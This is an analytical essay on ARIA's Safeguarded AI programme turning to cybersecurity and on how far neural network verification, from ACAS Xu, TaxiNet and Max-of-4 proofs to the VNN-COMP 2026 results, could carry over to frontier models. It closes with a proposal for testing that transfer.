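- It said it would reject proposals with no plausible path to deployment.
- It promised introductions to a network of infrastructure operators and security specialists, who would also help teams to write realistic specifications.
- It may give more money to a team whose system is ready for deployment.
- If a team has taken no steps toward deployment within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly.

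These measures are stronger than anything ARIA published about adoption in 2024, especially the last, which puts pressure on a team after its grant has run out. However, none of them requires an operator to commit anything. ARIA covers all of a project's costs and welcomes contributions from applicants but does not require them. It had required outside money from the machine learning organization, whose results would have gone mainly to other parts of the programme, but not from the projects whose success depends on outside users.

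ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects. The programme's web page describes them as a group, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, and lists no committed user for any of them. Google or the phone makers would have to ship the Android code, and companies that run AI agents would have to install the containment software, so ARIA's most useful next announcement would be a commitment from one of these organizations. The call is still open. ARIA says on the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it reviews new proposals every quarter and expects to fund a small number.

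### Missing adopters or faster AI

ARIA may have dropped power grids and supply chains because nobody in those sectors was ready to adopt its results. The change came just before ARIA would have had to choose a few teams and look for real deployments. The 2026 call includes a route to adoption in its definition of a good target, which the 2024 criteria did not. ARIA also acknowledges in the call that old code and the need to run without interruption make new technology hard to adopt in critical infrastructure.

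ARIA never said that the first-phase teams had failed to find users, and SAILS had found industrial partners. ARIA announced its decision before the nine projects had finished and submitted their final reports. Cybersecurity is not obviously an easier market, since DARPA still has to subsidize the use of verified software even by armed services that are interested in it.

ARIA's explanation, that AI progressed faster than it had assumed, accounts very well for the end of the machine learning phase but less well for the end of the cyber-physical demonstrations. Better models should make it easier to build a guaranteed controller for a power grid, and grid operators still have reasons to distrust AI. ARIA must have had another reason for moving to a different field when its original one was becoming more tractable.

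ARIA's explanation is partly about adopters. Ammann gives two reasons for the new thesis: the speed of AI progress and the reduced likelihood of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. Such an agreement could have created customers by requiring AI developers to use the method, much as Tegmark and Omohundro hope legislation will. Without one, the people impressed by a successful demonstration on a power grid would have had no obligation to act on it.

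Dalrymple's reasons for preferring software also concern adoption. He said that the programme has to have an effect sooner if AI will change society sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. A software maintainer can replace one component in weeks, while a grid operator may need years to approve a new controller. On this account, the original industries remained as suitable for demonstrating guarantees, but AI progress left less time to wait for them.

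This combined explanation fits the published record better than either one alone. ARIA's assessments of the nine teams' deployment plans would be a good test. If most of the plans were credible, impatience with slow industries explains the change better than a lack of interested users does. If few were credible, ARIA's emphasis on AI progress left out an important part of the explanation.

In 2024 ARIA excluded verified software because people already knew it could be done. In 2026 it made verified software its first choice, citing HACMS as proof that it could be done. The evidence about feasibility had changed little in between. ARIA's aim had shifted from changing what people thought possible to getting something into use, and the better-established field suited the new aim.

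### What Kathleen Fisher's appointment shows

Kathleen Fisher, who managed HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive, but the programme began moving towards cybersecurity before she took up the post. Dalrymple had already proposed the verified firewall and cited HACMS in November 2025, and her predecessor had approved the cancellation of the machine learning award. ARIA settled on cybersecurity for the applications in 2026. Fisher may have influenced that decision, but ARIA has not described her part in it.

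Her program, HACMS, has influenced how ARIA argues for the new direction. Both the thesis and the cybersecurity call cite it as evidence that verified systems survive determined attack. The call refers to "real-world, in-use vehicle control systems", which overstates the case, since the helicopter was a test aircraft. The call does not mention the weak specifications that the red team found, although ARIA's plan to have operators check specifications addresses that problem.

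ARIA has adopted several of HACMS's methods, including an independent red team and components that fit into existing systems. Fisher also knows better than most people how slowly a successful demonstration can lead to wider use. These methods and Fisher's experience don't give ARIA a customer, though, and HACMS itself ended without a published commitment to buy. ARIA's blue teams have until November 2027 to secure one, starting from a list of contacts.

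## Whether proofs about small learned components carry over to frontier models

ARIA now wants to verify software that would surround an AI model, which would leave the model's own behavior unproved. Behavior is harder to verify because nobody can tell what a network is meant to do by reading its learned parameters. Researchers have still proved things about small networks. Some took their problem from aviation, where outside experts knew what the network had to do, and others made up their own. Comparing the two gives a rough check on whether proofs about a partner's problem are better evidence about frontier models than proofs about a researcher's own.

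### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Engineers later trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers as input and has about 13,000 parameters.

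Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice on an input nobody had tried. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) aimed to rule this out for whole ranges of inputs.

The networks consist mostly of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we knew which case applied to every unit, the network would reduce to linear arithmetic, which the standard simplex algorithm handles well. But each network has 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ combinations are far too many to try. Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property and lets some units break the ReLU rule temporarily. It repairs them one at a time and tries both cases only for units that keep needing repair. Trying both cases for about 10 percent of the units often settled all the others. If the search shows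 that no violating input exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

The researchers checked ten properties. One requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Of the 171 network-property pairs they reported, they proved the property for 130, found a violation in 36, and ran out of time on five. The finished pairs took about ten days of computing in total.

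Most of the violations came from a mistake in the first specification, even though the field had decades of experience. Katz and colleagues had assumed that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This failed on 35 networks because they tend to repeat their previous advisory, behavior that the researchers report turned out to be acceptable. Another violation was a real disagreement with the original table, which the researchers expected retraining to fix.

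The Federal Aviation Administration was at most a loose partner. Katz and colleagues thank one of its officials for comments, and Intel paid for part of the work. But the team already had much of the knowledge a partner would supply, because one researcher, Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on the collision-avoidance method. The paper calls the networks an early prototype and mentions no commitment to install them.

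The demonstration problem from aviation has a few physically meaningful inputs and a table for checking the answers. Even so, the proofs cover only one advisory at a time. Katz and colleagues left for later work whether an aircraft that follows the advisories will avoid a collision.

### Boeing's taxiing network and the missing specification

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program addressed vehicles with learned components, and Boeing again supplied one of the problems. Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses a neural network, TaxiNet, to estimate the airplane's distance from the taxiway centerline and its angle to that line from a wing camera's pictures. An ordinary controller then uses these estimates to steer. The version of TaxiNet described in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers.

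In ACAS Xu, an engineer can express "near and approaching from the left" as ranges for five numbers, but no such ranges exist for "a picture taken two meters left of the center line". *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) considers a similar taxiing system whose camera images are 360 by 200 pixels in three colors, or 216,000 numbers each. Specifying which of these images show a taxiway from a given position is about as hard as the network's own task.

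Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used systematic testing instead of proof in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. The team, which included two Boeing researchers, wrote descriptions of runway scenes and ran them in a flight simulator to look for failures. They sorted the failures by cause and retrained the network. This eliminated several of the failures but guaranteed nothing about scenes that the simulator did not produce.

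*Assumption Generation* leaves the network out of the analysis. Boeing's engineers could not specify the pictures, but the industry partner supplied two safety properties for the airplane as a whole. The researchers used these and a simplified model of the airplane and its controller to work out what the network would have to output for the airplane to stay safe. Someone must still show that the network meets this requirement on real pictures, or monitor for violations while the airplane is moving.

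A third approach replaces the camera with a second neural network, trained to generate taxiway pictures. The combined network takes as input the airplane's position, its angle, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Researchers can then state properties as ranges, as they did for ACAS Xu. The guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so a puddle or a patch of snow missing from its training data may fall outside the proof.

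Two more studies tested disturbances to the pictures. *VeriX* (2022) examined changes of up to 5 percent in pixel values, using a simpler network that its researchers trained on the taxiing pictures. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to the pictures and simulated an airplane that starts five meters off center. The airplane failed to meet the requirement of being within one meter of the center line after 100 meters with a probability of at least 90 percent.

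The cost of *SAVER*'s method does not depend on the size of the network. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most β of being further off, it needs n samples:

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

With ε at 0.1 and β at 0.001, this gives 381 samples, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion. The method would therefore carry over to a frontier model more easily than any of the proofs. But it covers only the kind of input the researchers sampled, and an attacker would look for other kinds.

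### A task that researchers invented

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task, called Max-of-4, has no industrial user. Each transformer has one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and on average they answer correctly on 99.92 percent of all possible inputs.

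There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so trying them all is a feasible way to prove a network's accuracy. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the input would multiply the number of operations by more than 64.

The researchers found proofs that take less computation by working out how the networks do the task. One part of the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and another part copies the number with the most weight to the output. Using this structure, they proved that they only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favorable order. The proof took about four million times less computation and still guaranteed an accuracy of 95 percent on average.

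Cutting the computation needed for the proof by another factor of 16 reduced the guarantee to 70 percent. Some variants that needed similar computation guaranteed practically nothing, because the researchers had to assume that any part of the network they had not explained would do as much damage as possible. In one case they simplified three tables of numbers that the network multiplies together. The actual error was small, but the proof had to allow for the worst combination of three errors. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

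This problem appeared in a single-layer network. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation for why their small errors don't build up. They suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, funded the project. Its founder, Paul Christiano, advised the researchers and had co-written the work on typical-case arguments that they cite. A funder that works on the same question can use a discouraging answer, so it has less reason to prefer a demonstration that merely looks good. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later described another use for compact proofs, which is to judge explanations of a network, since a better explanation allows a shorter proof with a stronger guarantee.

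### The distance to a frontier model

Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish how large the models are. OpenAI did publish the size of GPT-3 in 2020, at 175 billion parameters. Some recent open models have about a trillion, so GPT-3 is a conservative example of a frontier model's size. GPT-3 accepts up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

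| | ACAS Xu | TaxiNet | Max-of-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | Aviation | Boeing | The researchers | Not applicable |
| Parameters | About 13,000 per network | 203,000 in one version with a picture generator | About 8,300 | 175 billion |
| Input | Five measurements | A camera picture, or four numbers with the generator | Four whole numbers | Up to 2,048 tokens of text |
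| Specification | Rules for advisories, and a table to compare with | Limits on the airplane's position, but none for pictures | The largest number | None for most behavior |

GPT-3 has about 13 million times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. The gap in the number of inputs is much larger. Max-of-4 has 16.8 million possible inputs, while the number of possible texts of GPT-3's maximum length has more than 9,600 digits. A proof can cover inputs in groups instead of one at a time, but nobody has a way to group texts as convenient as the ranges of distances used for ACAS Xu.

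Of the three, TaxiNet's specification problem is the most like a frontier model's, because its inputs are also hard to describe. The solution in *Assumption Generation* works because an airplane's position is measurable and its safe positions are easy to define. The state of an AI agent's sandbox could also be measurable, with safe states that are easy to define, but this isn't true of a chatbot's advice.

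### What the tools could verify in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools for this kind of proof every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu questions. Each question had a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set took at most six hours, compared with about ten days for a slightly smaller set in 2017. Some of the speedup comes from the modern graphics processors the tools ran on.

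Most leading tools now calculate upper and lower limits for the values in each layer, and split the problem into cases when the limits are too loose to settle the question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the 3,373 questions in the main track, by either proving the property or finding a violation. Some questions were easy, since a deliberately simple tool that one of the organizers entered as a baseline settled 46 percent.

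The table shows some of the largest networks and richest properties in the competition, with α,β-CROWN's results.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Small changes to a picture's pixels do not change its label | 18 of 18 proved |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same, for small pictures | 123 of 200 proved |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | The plan stays close enough to the grid's physical limits when demand changes | 62 proved, 6 violated, of 69 |
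| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | Estimates stay in an expected range, or change in the right direction | 45 proved, 17 violated, of 62 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | A system that starts in the certified region stays there | 6 proved, 6 violated, of 12 |
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the right class | 418 proved, 662 violated, of 1,080 |

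VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, and GPT-3 is about 1,270 times larger. VGG16 has been in the competition since 2022, so the maximum size has not grown in four years. Each proof covers only one picture and others almost identical to it, and does not show that the network recognizes dogs in general.

The vision transformers are a better guide to frontier models because they share the same basic design. But they are about two million times smaller than GPT-3, and researchers simplified them further to make verification possible. The best credible result is a set of proofs for 123 of 200 pictures. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The test also excludes pictures with easily found violations, which makes a false proof hard to catch.

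A network's parameter count can be a misleading guide to how hard it is to verify. An image-generation test in the competition includes networks of up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer components, and the best tools settled 20 of its 21 questions. However, those questions vary only five input numbers. Difficulty also depends on the details of a network, and a technique called ReluSplitter rewrites networks to be harder to verify without changing what they compute. The third-placed tool settled 78 percent of a set that mixed such networks with the originals.

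Engineers also often train networks to be easier to verify, which reduces their accuracy somewhat. One classifier in the competition, trained to resist relatively large changes to its pictures, labels only 58 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Frontier developers do not train their models to be easier to verify and would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy.

The richest properties involve smaller networks with fewer inputs, which usually have physical meanings. Collins Aerospace supplied the network that estimates an aircraft part's remaining life, and its engineers could say how the estimate should respond to changes in sensor readings. The grid planner is a small version of the kind of problem ARIA originally chose. In both cases, knowledge of the field provided properties that go beyond small changes to pixels.

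The sentence classifier comes closest to protecting a language model. It sorts messages, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and could act as a filter in a larger system. But a separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input. ARIA's proposed output checks have a similar limit.

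These proofs are also less trustworthy than proofs in Lean. A neural network verifier usually reports only that a property holds, without a proof that a separate program can check. In the competition's main track, one tool produced 94 wrong or unsupported answers, the winner produced one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, produced none. The organizers hope to require checkable proofs eventually. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, which suggests that AI may speed up work on verifiers as well as proofs about ordinary software.

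In September 2026, the developers of NeuralSAT, another competitor, published a first step toward verifying large GPT models.

### Where the aviation problems and the invented task stopped

Neither the aviation problems nor the invented task has led to a proof about a frontier model's behavior, for partly different reasons. ACAS Xu became a standard test and helped make the tools much faster. Researchers then applied the methods to larger networks, but not to the same kinds of properties. They could prove that an ACAS Xu network gives sensible advice across a wide range of situations, while for VGG16 they proved only that 18 pictures keep their labels under small changes. ACAS Xu was useful to aviation because its inputs were meaningful, an advantage that did not carry over to the larger networks.

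TaxiNet exposed the specification problem more clearly. A researcher free to choose any task would have little reason to start with camera images, since nobody can describe them precisely. But Boeing's airplane needed a camera, so researchers had to find substitutes for the missing specification. Some groups still made the problem easier by training a simpler network or replacing the camera with an image generator.

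Max-of-4 avoided the specification problem, because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is largest. That made it a good way to study how much computation proofs need. When a guarantee fell from 95 to 70 percent, the researchers knew the cause was their reasoning about the network, not a badly written requirement. In TaxiNet, it would be harder to tell a weak proof from a poor model of what the camera sees.

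Verifying a frontier model involves both specifying what to prove and reasoning through the network. The aviation work is better evidence about specification, and the invented task about the difficulty of reasoning through a network. A partner's involvement did not make a demonstration transfer better overall, although it made the important problem of specification harder to avoid. Three cases with different dates, methods and budgets cannot show how much of this was due to the partners.

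### How to measure transfer

Researchers usually discuss transfer after a demonstration succeeds, when optimism is easy, but they could build a test of transfer into the demonstration. They would develop their method on small systems while someone else kept a larger network hidden from them. Before seeing it, they would publish the property to be proved, the assumptions they were allowed to make, the computing budget, and a prediction of how well the method would do. Whoever held the larger network could publish a cryptographic hash of it in advance, so that nobody could replace it with an easier one undetected.

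Gross and colleagues worked out their explanation on one network and then confirmed that it held for all 151, which tested transfer between networks of the same size. In the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition, participants had to choose their tools' settings before the organizers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing.

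The competition does not fully solve the selection problem, because participants propose many of the tests and vote on which ones enter the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 main-track tests. These were not necessarily easy, since the team removed pictures that a basic version of its own method could handle and still could not settle 77 of the 200 transformer questions. Even so, the held-back system in a transfer test should come from someone with no stake in the method.

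The larger system must also have more layers, not just a larger vocabulary. The computation required for Gross and colleagues' 95 percent proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary and the square of the input length. With GPT-3's figures, the formula gives roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations, or between one and two percent of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That amount looks feasible, but the formula applies only to a one-layer network of this design on this task. The main difficulty is that errors are likely to build up as layers are added, so a better test would develop the method on networks with one and two layers and reserve networks with four and eight for testing.

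The researchers would need several sizes, because one comparison can mislead. Ladner and colleagues tested a standard and a wider version of image classifiers on 10,000 pictures each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. For small changes to the pictures, widening the network raised the share that α,β-CROWN could not settle from 6.6 to 14.3 percent. For larger changes the share stayed at 1.3 percent, so testing only those would have suggested that width hardly matters.

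The score could be the ratio of guaranteed accuracy to true accuracy, which Gross and colleagues already calculate. Suppose the researchers predict a ratio of at least 0.5 on the four-layer network, within a fixed budget. If they get 0.6, they have some evidence that the method carries over, and they can test the eight-layer network next. If the ratio is close to zero, they know the network size at which the method stopped carrying over.

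This would measure only how hard it is to reason about larger networks. To test specifications, the researchers could finish their tools and then ask an outside expert to write new properties, counting how many the tools could express and how many the expert later had to correct. At least one ACAS Xu property would have needed correction. For a system like TaxiNet, they could hold back real camera footage from another airport in different weather and measure how much of it the image generator could reproduce. The proof would not cover images the generator could not reproduce.

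The developer of a frontier model could supply the held-back system without promising to use the result. A family of models trained the same way at increasing sizes would work well. If no developer agreed, the organizers could use open models. Researchers might already have studied existing ones, so the organizers would have to train a new model or choose one released after the predictions were made.
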